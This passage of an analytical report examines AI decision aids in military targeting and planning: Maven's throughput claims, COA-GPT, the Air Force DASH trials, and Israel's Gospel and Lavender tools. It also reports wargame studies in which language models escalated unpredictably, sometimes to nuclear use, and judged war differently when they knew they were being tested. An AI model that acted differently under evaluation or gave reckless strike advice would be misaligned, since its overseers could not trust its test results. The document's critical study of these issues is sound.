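The date is also uncertain, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place the achievement in 2022, while CSIS attributes it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Because the system is in operational use, Probasco did not publish details that would show what "performance" meant, such as how many targets the cell handled per hour or how many it got wrong. The claim is decent evidence that Maven removes a lot of clerical labour, but the factor of one hundred is too unreliable to use in planning a headquarters.

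Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. With 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time per decision, which has to cover everything from checking the target's label to approving the shot. Software could reject the obvious mistakes beforehand and leave more time for the rest, but then people would no longer be making all 1,000 decisions.

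### A thousand targets a day, or five thousand

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before, but gives no earlier figure to support the comparison. The count also reflects the whole air campaign, including aircraft, bombs and months of planning, so it can't show how much of the result came from software.

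Later figures suggest that preparation explains a good part of the first-day total. Stanley's total of 2,000 for the first four days leaves an average of roughly 330 a day for days two to four. His total for the 38-day air war was 13,000, or about 340 a day. If Maven could find and process 1,000 new targets every day and this alone set the pace, the rate should not have dropped by two-thirds after the first day. A list drawn up before the war would produce such a peak, but so would a later shortage of munitions or aircraft.

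The figure of 5,000 a day refers to targets processed, not targets struck. In the GZERO interview, Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. The higher figure is about fifteen times the number of targets that US forces actually hit on an average day. The increase may also rest on a single person's estimate. In Manson's book, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the Maven programme, gives the same ratio, saying that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

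Figures like these change as people repeat them. Sandboxx reports that Maven nominates up to 1,000 targets an hour, while Manson reports 1,000 a day and Probasco describes a hope of 1,000 decisions an hour. Stanley says in one part of his statement that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and in another that the time to coordinate targeting at Central Command fell from weeks to hours. He could be describing different steps, but he doesn't specify which.

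Almost all of these numbers come from officials who run the programme or people close to it, and no outside body has published a check. The totals include targets struck by mistake without counting them separately, and the first day's strikes included the school at Minab. To judge whether Maven improves decisions, one would need to know how many nominated targets people rejected, how many strikes hit the wrong thing, and how both rates compare with those of staffs working without it, but none of these figures is public.

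### From Project Maven to a permanent programme

Maven grew out of frustration with spreadsheets. In 2011 Cukor helped US forces in Afghanistan start using Palantir's data platform, which had 250 users within eight weeks, according to Lawfare. Combining records from separate files on the platform was enough, without AI, to show that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

Project Maven introduced AI to this work in 2017. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work signed a memo that set up a small team under Cukor, which would start with drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against military work, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Stanley says the team learned that good image recognition achieved little while analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens. The project therefore shifted from building a tool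 that spots objects towards building a platform where people can do the whole job.

The 18th Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. The developers then delivered a new version every 90 days, and soldiers used each one in an exercise, which quickly exposed what didn't work. Commanders judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets instead of by a fixed list of features. This was an unusual way to buy software. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting.

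The contracts grew as more people used the system. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year deal worth up to $480 million to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven had about 20,000 active users in 2025. CSIS inferred about 80,000 by 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, but Stanley's figure of "over 50 thousand" in May 2026 suggests slower growth.

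On 9 March 2026, during the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. This status gives a programme its own budget line and a place in the five-year spending plan, and requires the services to organise training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg wants Maven to be central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.

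A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that they would watch whether Maven stays a platform for awareness and information or becomes one for command and control, and called these "two fundamentally different things". In the official's example, a command and control platform would be used to target directly, while an awareness platform would only come up with targets and turn them over to people for review. The difference is real, but the demonstrations already blur it, because the person who reviews the target can order the strike a few clicks later in the same window. Maven remains a decision aid because a person must click to order the strike, but a permanent programme with many more automated workflows will have many places where that click could be removed.

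Progress since the memo is hard to judge. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026) named Colonel Molly Solsbury as the new head and reported a budget request of more than $1.5 billion to widen access. Its sources cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed very little to show that Maven was moving beyond fragmented deployments, and an official would not say whether every combatant command had the latest tools. All the commands do use the system, though, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

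Use of Maven is spreading. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced that all its commands, including the reserves, could have Maven accounts. The previous licence had covered only selected units on a secret network. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month that summer. Poland's defence ministry also plans to buy it.

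An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* said in effect that the Army was fielding Maven faster than it could teach soldiers to use it. Instructors are preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators. A soldier can learn the menus in a day, but learning when the yellow box is likely to be wrong takes experience with Maven's mistakes, which operators won't get if they only see it succeed in class.

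### Ukraine's Delta

Volunteers began building Delta, Ukraine's own awareness system, years before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022. Soldiers use it on ordinary laptops and tablets to see and report enemy positions on a shared map. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven, since both gather intelligence from many sources, mostly to support targeting. Delta's reach led Kateryna Bondar to ask, in the title of a 2024 report for CSIS, whether Ukraine already had a working version of the network the Pentagon has been trying to build. Ukraine's forces also use Maven. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Maven helps them combine data from thousands of sensors and pick a countermeasure for each incoming Russian attack drone. This matches targets to assets as in the truck example, but the decision is easier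 because an attack drone on its way to a city is almost certainly hostile and has nobody inside.

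## Software that drafts plans for a commander to choose from

Maven's asset ranking is used for narrow questions, such as which aircraft could hit one truck, while planning software is used for broader ones, such as how a brigade should cross a defended river. The software produces a course of action, which gives each unit a task, a place and often a time.

Tools that generate courses of action usually work in four steps. The staff enters the commander's aim, the available forces and any constraints, such as a bridge that must stay intact. The software produces candidate plans, then simulates each one or scores it with a formula. Finally, it displays a few side by side, often with the expected losses, and the commander picks one, edits one or rejects them all. These tools are decision aids because no unit moves until the commander gives an order.

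### Deep Green

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to build such a system, called Deep Green, around 2008. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) says a commander would sketch a plan by hand and explain it aloud, and the software would work out what the commander intended. It would then generate options for every side, including the enemy, and estimate how likely various futures were.

AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, lists three parts of the system: Commander's Associate (the drawing interface), Blitzkrieg (the simulation) and Crystal Ball. Crystal Ball would work mainly during the operation, taking in reports from the Army's existing command systems, updating the odds of each possible future and dropping those that had become unlikely. Suppose a commander sketches a crossing at the northern bridge, and the simulation branches on whether the enemy's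 reserve moves north or south. When scouts report the reserve heading north, Crystal Ball drops the southern branch and prompts the commander to draw alternatives for the northern one.

The designers expected resistance to plans written by a machine. "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action", according to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, though DARPA intended to sponsor work on them anyway. The reluctance fits the evidence that experienced officers usually recognise a situation and act on the first suitable response. Officers who pick a plan from a screen may also skip the thinking that drawing one up requires. Later tools mostly let the software write the first draft.

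### COA-GPT

Large language models made it easy to draft plans. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of all friendly and enemy units and their positions, and extracts from military doctrine. The model produced several plans within seconds, each with a name, a purpose and a picture. The user chose one and used ordinary English to ask for changes.

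Goecks and Waytowich tested their planning software in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat back across. They report that the software produced better plans than a human expert and earlier AI methods, and did so faster.

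Very different plans can get the same score under this rule. Suppose plan A gets ten units across, destroys twelve enemy units and loses six of its own, for 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 points. Plan B gets six across, destroys ten and loses none, for 60 + 100 = 160. Few commanders would be indifferent between them. Goecks and Waytowich also counted each side's casualties separately, which would reveal the difference. But in their design the software ran its analysis only after the commander had approved a final plan, so the commander chose from descriptions and pictures before seeing any results.

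The opponent was also easy to plan against. The game's built-in program moved enemy forces into fixed defensive positions and flew their aircraft on a set patrol. The human feedback consisted of two standardised instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can turn a mission into orders and accept corrections, but not whether officers under pressure would notice what needs correcting.

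### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has since tested planning software with serving officers in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, teams of programmers build tools in a week or two and try them out with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight. Most of the published results come from the Air Force's own press office.

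| Experiment | Task | People without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out what could be done about an object or unit | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent workable | Under one minute, 97 per cent workable for the best tool |
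| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in a row | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one officer's account |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, in which battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The software's error rate was about the same as theirs. The battle managers always used the software second, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold improvement, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

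The second round had seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software wrote plans about 400 times faster than people did. Major General Robert Claude, who reported the times, said that some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A plan like that looks sensible unless the reader knows the weapon and has checked the forecast. The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both statements can be true, since people make mistakes too and Claude gave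 no error rate.

The factor of 400 doesn't include the time needed to check the plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan for problems such as cloud, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the human staff took to write three.

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British officers faced problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. The exercise produced the most striking figures, the 97 and 48 per cent in the table, which Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force did the scoring itself. Henley does not name the judges, give their criteria for "viable", or say whether they knew which plans had come from software.

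The comparison also favoured the machines in several ways, most of which Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the officers under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but people forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent score compares the best tool with typical human performance, and no scores for the other tools are public.

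So the 48 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well an experienced staff performs on familiar work. The result does suggest that software handles a lot of unfamiliar data better than tired people do, and staffs often face these conditions in war.

The test covered only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, writing courses of action. The teams used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, and people added weather effects by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six commercial tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The published results don't include how often officers who were shown a mixture of good and bad plans chose a good one, which is the most important figure for a decision aid.

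In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One tool proposed actions, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and the last built a full plan around each match. Ohlund described the aim as being able to "present the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander" (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). When tools run in a chain, a mistake by the first carries into the rest. If each tool were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

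The officers in MASH evaluated the tools while programmers sat behind them and made the changes they asked for. This is a good way to improve software, but it weakens the evaluation because the officers were judging tools they had helped to build. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still under way. Henley's article on a later round, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These will be harder to score, because judges can look up whether an aircraft has enough fuel but not how many aircraft a target is worth.

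### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

DASH problems last minutes or hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine a much larger job, planning a day's air strikes, which takes 72 hours, and work out what an AI system could do at each stage. No such system exists yet, so the benefits they describe are estimates.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What software could do | What people would still do |
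|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Outside the study | Set the aims and priorities |
| Target list | 60–36 | Keep one current list for all commands | Choose targets and rank them |
| Weapons and mission planning | 48–18 | Gather data on aircraft, weapons and crews | Choose the weapons and plan each mission |
| Allocation | 48–18, alongside mission planning | Assign aircraft to missions and schedule them | Review and revise the schedule |
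| Orders | 18–12 | Write out call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Review and approve |

A choice of plans is most useful when something changes late. The target list locks 36 hours before flying starts. To add a target after that, planners must take aircraft from another mission and then change that mission's tankers, escorts and timings. Staff can rarely work through all these changes in time. Software could do so quickly and show the commander several versions, each dropping or delaying something different. It can calculate how much fuel and time each swap would take, but the commander has to decide which targets matter more.

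A plan can also fail because of a fact that nobody entered. In one example, the software finds two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the cruise missiles a target requires. But the pilots' squadron may have the only record of whether they are qualified to use the missile. Without that record, the plan looks workable, and someone still has to phone the squadron to check.

They think software could speed up steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours, but warn that commanders may then cut the people and hours set aside for judgement.

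### Escalation in wargames

Advice on whether to strike at all is harder to assess than an aircraft schedule, which has a measurable cost, so researchers have tested language models in simulated crises to see how aggressive their choices are.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional nations and choose actions turn by turn. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No humans played the same game, so the study can't show that people would have escalated less. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the simulated teams agreed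 on much, but the simulated teams could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on earlier work of this kind to warn against overconfidence, but still describes such models as valuable when human operators control them.

All those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests newer ones in simulated nuclear crises and describes their reasoning as sophisticated. The wording of the scenarios matters a great deal. In one, the model reads that its opponent wants to overthrow its government, that defeat means the end of the country's independence, and that despite the nuclear taboo "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be following a strong hint. A staff officer who requested options in similar language might get similarly drastic plans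 without realising that the wording had produced them.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states in its title a further reason for caution about test results. If a model's judgements about war change when someone is testing its values, restrained answers on a test do not guarantee restrained advice in a headquarters. Wargames can therefore show that a model is capable of proposing something reckless, but they are poor evidence of how often it would do so in real planning.

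### What a menu does to the choice

Software that shows a commander five plans may give them more choice than software that recommends one, depending on which five it shows.

#### Options left out

The most serious gaps can arise before the software writes any plan. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the problem is. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the models' briefs. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the models, the pass rate was 58 per cent when one document stated the answer and 33 per cent when the model had to infer it.

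About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, so checking the brief for false statements would not reveal the omission, and a staff planning from it may never consider flying from an airfield in one of those countries. The models did worst at identifying what the commander still needed to know before deciding, passing only 31 per cent of those items.

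A human team might miss just as much. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Scale AI, had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team takes a week or more to write one. Another language model graded the briefs, though its verdicts matched those of four trained planners about as well as the planners' verdicts matched one another. The models also had to keep to 3,000 words, and scored higher without that limit. Even so, the results are recent and cover some of the strongest models available, so they are a good reason not to assume that a fluent brief is complete.

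#### Options that differ only on the surface

Three plans can look different on a map and still send the main force over the same bridge. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance of being workable. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one is workable is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. If all three fail when the bridge is down and succeed otherwise, the second and third plans don't raise the chance above 70 per cent.

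US planning doctrine requires courses of action to be distinguishable, partly because human staffs are tempted to present one serious plan next to two that nobody would choose. The published DASH results report the number of options and their validity, but do not measure how different the options were. DARPA's DISCORD programme seeks software that gives commanders a "portfolio of diverse strategies". A useful test would be to list the assumptions behind each plan and check whether any single assumption, if false, would make every plan fail.

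#### The order of the list

People tend to favour what they see first, especially when they are short of time. The order may also be due to chance. Suppose the software simulates two plans 20 times each and lists the one that averages 71 points above the one that averages 70. If each plan's scores have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so another 20 runs of each could easily reverse the order.

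An inexpensive experiment could measure how a plan's position on the screen affects whether officers choose it. Researchers would show officers the same plans in different random orders and count how often they chose the top one. If they chose it much more often than chance would predict, the screen layout would be influencing their choices.

#### More plans than anyone can read

In DASH 2, two companies each used software to produce more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to read those for a single problem, and 50 hours to read all of one company's solutions. Ohlund said that having this many solutions gives commanders options to pursue several attacks at once.

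The software has to reduce the 300 plans to a handful, and the rule it uses matters more than the number it started with. If it keeps the five highest-scoring plans, they may all be versions of the same attack, because similar plans get similar scores. If it keeps the best plan of each type, someone must define the types, and a slow plan with low losses is kept only if that person counted it as a separate type.

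## What makes an approval a decision

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Any system that waits for a click fits that description on paper, even though people can click without deciding anything. One test is what would have happened if the recommendation had been wrong. Suppose the truck from the earlier examples was carrying bread. If the officer who approved the strike had a good chance of finding that out, and could then have stopped it, she made a decision. If she would have approved it regardless, she only passed on an outcome that the software, or whoever configured it, had already determined.

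To have that chance, she needs time, information from outside the tool, an understanding of why the software recommended the target, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. Oliverio reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 argued similarly that an approval button alone doesn't show control, and that people also need time, information, the power to challenge a recommendation, and an audit afterwards.

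### The five conditions

The officer needs enough time for a check that could change her mind. Seeing whether a yellow box contains a truck takes seconds, but finding out who has been driving the truck can take hours. Any fixed minimum time would be arbitrary, because experienced officers often decide quickly and well, and a crew under fire can't wait. But experts who decide quickly rely on recognising the situation in front of them, and they can recognise almost nothing in a name with a score beside it.

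She also needs information that did not come through the tool. If the software has attached the wrong radio call to the truck, rereading its summary will only show her the same mistake, while a call to a unit that can see the road might expose it. Wolf, in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, considers checks that a target really is military particularly crucial when software helps to select it. But armies built these platforms to bring all their information into one place, so there may be no outside source left. Two reports that look independent may also come from the same intercept. Both problems make outside information hard to get, but a second look at the same data still can't replace it.

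The officer should understand the reason for a recommendation before she approves it. Doctors act on blood tests whose chemistry they couldn't explain, but those tests have known error rates, measured on patients like the ones being treated, and patients don't change their blood to fool them. Battlefield software is harder to test under the conditions it will face, and an enemy may try to fool it. Knowing the reason also tells the officer what to check. If she knows that the software marked a man because of his telephone, she can ask who is carrying it today, a question she wouldn't know to ask if she saw only a score of 87.

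An officer who discovers the bread but cannot stop the strike has not decided anything either. But armies depend on people following orders, and an analyst who can veto an operation may let a real launcher escape and get soldiers killed. She only needs to be able to delay the strike on this one target until someone senior has read her reasons.

Finally, authority to refuse is worth little if using it ruins a career. The penalty can be informal, such as a commander who counts approvals and shouts at slow staff. No army can promise that refusals will never have consequences, because some officers will refuse good targets out of laziness or fear. The condition is therefore only that nobody should suffer for a refusal backed by reasons. Approvals should face the same scrutiny, because approving everything becomes the safe choice if officers have to explain only their refusals.

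### Gospel

The hardest public test of these conditions comes from Gaza, where Israel has used two such tools since the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) nominates buildings and other objects as targets, while Lavender deals with people.

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), describe Gospel as a tool that combines many datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) quotes an interview in which Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that the machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 operation in Gaza, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year.

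For that investigation, +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One former officer said that a person looks over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Another source, who had worked in the army's target-production unit, said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

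The army says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Software alone doesn't explain that pace. Almost half of the targets in the first five days (1,329 of 2,687) were "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. People set the policy of including them. One source insisted that "everything is intentional", including the civilian deaths.

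### What the officers said about Lavender

Nearly everything the public has heard about the second tool comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had first-hand experience using AI to generate targets. Everything in this account is their allegation unless another source is named.

The officers said that Lavender learned the traits of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters, such as how they communicated, and looked for those traits in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. At its peak, the list of suspected militants included 37,000 people, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without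 examining the intelligence behind each name.

One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, checking from the voice that the person was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked men and signalled when they entered their family homes, where the air force bombed them.

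Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that is not a count of innocent people killed, because the army did not kill everyone on the list and the error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could be between about 7 and 13 per cent through chance alone. The threshold matters more than this sampling error. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would normally let in more mistakes than the sample had shown. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative", which would make civilians with similar habits look suspicious.

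The check on sex could catch only one kind of error. The army assumed that the armed groups' military wings contained no women, so it took a woman's voice to mean that the software had made a mistake. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves the 80 men who are not militants. Spending an hour instead of 20 seconds listening for a man's voice would not save any of the 80, because the voice could belong to a fighter's son who has borrowed his phone.

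A shortage of time doesn't seem to explain the 20 seconds either. B. said that he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, so he could probably have spent several minutes on each, even with a lot of other work. If his account is accurate, the army had decided that junior suspects weren't worth the time. Another source defended this, saying that officers should investigate senior commanders individually and accept the software's margin of error for everyone else.

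### What the military says, and what others have confirmed

The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom the army may attack. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF says that an analyst independently examines the evidence and identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other professionals. It also says that nobody may rely solely on either tool and that each strike needs its own assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

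| Condition | Gospel, as unnamed sources describe it | Lavender, as unnamed sources describe it | The military's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "No time to delve deep" | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | Thorough examination, with no duration given |
| Outside information | Not described | None required | For Gospel, additional sources where relevant |
| Understanding | Staff work from a checklist | No need to look at the raw intelligence | Analysts examine the evidence independently |
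| Authority to refuse | Not described | Officers treated a mark almost as an order | An intelligence officer and a commander must each approve |
| No penalty for refusing | Superiors judged staff by the number of targets | Superiors shouted for more targets | Not addressed |

If the sources are right, approvals of junior Lavender suspects failed all five conditions. If the military is right, its procedures largely meet the first four, though its statement doesn't say whether anyone pressed analysts to produce more.

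Part of the conflict may arise because the military describes what its procedures require, while the sources describe what they say people did. Both descriptions could be accurate. Other parts are harder to reconcile. The military told the Guardian that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which a commander of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. This is good evidence that the army had such a tool by 2021, when he says the army first used it. He also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", and the lecture doesn't show that officers approved the results without checking them.

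The military's description of Gospel has changed too. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* reported that the military said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time. In its current statement, the military denies that either tool selects targets on its own. The older wording may have been a reporter's loose paraphrase, or the military may have become more careful after the criticism.

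Later coverage provides less independent confirmation than its volume suggests. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises the Guardian's report, repeats B.'s remark about being a stamp of approval almost word for word, so it is very likely the same testimony. It adds that before the war several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, says nobody can fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems. Its author had initially argued that Gospel played a limited role, but wrote that the Lavender reports challenged many assumptions. The analysis concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

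Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters and killed many more civilians as a result. That supports the general claim of +972 Magazine's sources that the limits on civilian deaths had risen, though two of them put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative.

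The evidence establishes that both tools exist, that the military valued Gospel for its speed, and that the military's written procedures require human examination. The list of 37,000, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20 seconds still depend on the unnamed officers' accounts. These accounts are detailed, and some incriminate the speakers, which makes outright invention less likely. But they mostly describe the first weeks of the war, and they come from six people, too few to show how the whole army worked.

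If the officers are right, the army made a real decision about Lavender when it approved the system's lists, but that decision covered a category of people, most of whom no officer had examined. After that, Lavender worked much like an automated decision-maker, even though a person still had to approve each name. The military denies this as well and says its procedures forbid striking people by category.

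A fixed limit on civilian deaths can remove judgement from the approval in the same way. Under a limit of 15, a commander can approve a strike on a junior fighter that would also kill 14 neighbours without asking whether killing him is worth 14 lives or whether he could be hit later on an empty road. Dorsey warns that decision aids encourage this by turning a commander's weighing of military gain against civilian harm into a comparison of numbers.

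### "Accept, accept, accept"

The artillery targeter Katrina Manson describes, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", failed to decide in a different way. He had come to trust Maven, and nothing in GZERO Media's summary suggests that anyone shouted at him or ordered him to agree.

B. described a similar change. His unit checked Lavender's results at first, found that most were right, and eventually checked only the person's sex. This is understandable, because a careful checker finds few errors in a fairly accurate tool's results. If software is right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 50 targets in a row right in about 36 per cent of cases. After a run like that, checking the fifty-first target feels like a waste of time, although it is as likely to be wrong as the first. The five conditions make a decision possible, but they don't ensure that the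 person makes one.

The targeter's story is limited evidence because he was accepting potential targets as they came up on his screen, and others may have examined them again before anyone fired. Manson claims more broadly that the whole process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check, which would affect any later reviewers too.

### How many minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters keeps 20 people on duty around the clock, as many as in the targeting cell in the best-known claim about Maven. Together they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes a day. Manson puts Maven at 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 after, which would leave 28.8 and 5.76 person-minutes per target, respectively.

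These minutes must cover every task, including finding the target, estimating civilian harm, matching a weapon and briefing the commander. If only two of the 20 can approve a target, they have 2,880 minutes a day between them. That is just under three minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, and about 35 seconds at 5,000.

The calculation is only an illustration. The Pentagon has not published its real staffing in the Iran war, which may have been many times larger and spread over several headquarters. Many targets that the software processes also never reach a commander. US forces struck roughly 340 targets a day on average, and the same 20 people would have about 85 minutes for each of those.

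Some claims about staff size, output and review time cannot all be true. Twenty people cannot process 5,000 targets a day and also give each one half an hour of attention. That would take 150,000 person-minutes a day, which means about 104 people on duty at all times, or more than 300 working eight-hour shifts. An official who cites both a small staff and a large output should therefore say how many of the targets a person examined and for how long.

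### Judgement earlier in the process

A quick final approval can still be a real decision. Suppose an analyst traces the radio call to the truck, a colleague watches three days of drone video, and a lawyer studies who else uses the road, and together they spend six hours. A commander who reads their one-page note and approves the strike within a minute is relying on six hours of human judgement. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe targeting as a process with many stages and participants, so timing only the final approval can be badly misleading.

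Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who defend Gospel and Lavender as "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study the recommendations in a "target room". +972 Magazine's sources say that checking a junior Lavender suspect's sex was the only human supervision before the bombing, though one of them, B., added that a strike also needed an examination of the expected collateral damage. Both accounts could be true if recommendations to strike senior commanders were reviewed in the target room and those for junior suspects were not.

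No single person has to meet all five conditions, as long as the people who do the checking have what they need and can stop a bad target. But this argument holds only if people still carry out those earlier stages. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, after conversations with Palantir, that parts of its platform can be automated up to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. If software has done everything before that approval, the soldier has no colleagues' judgement to rely on.

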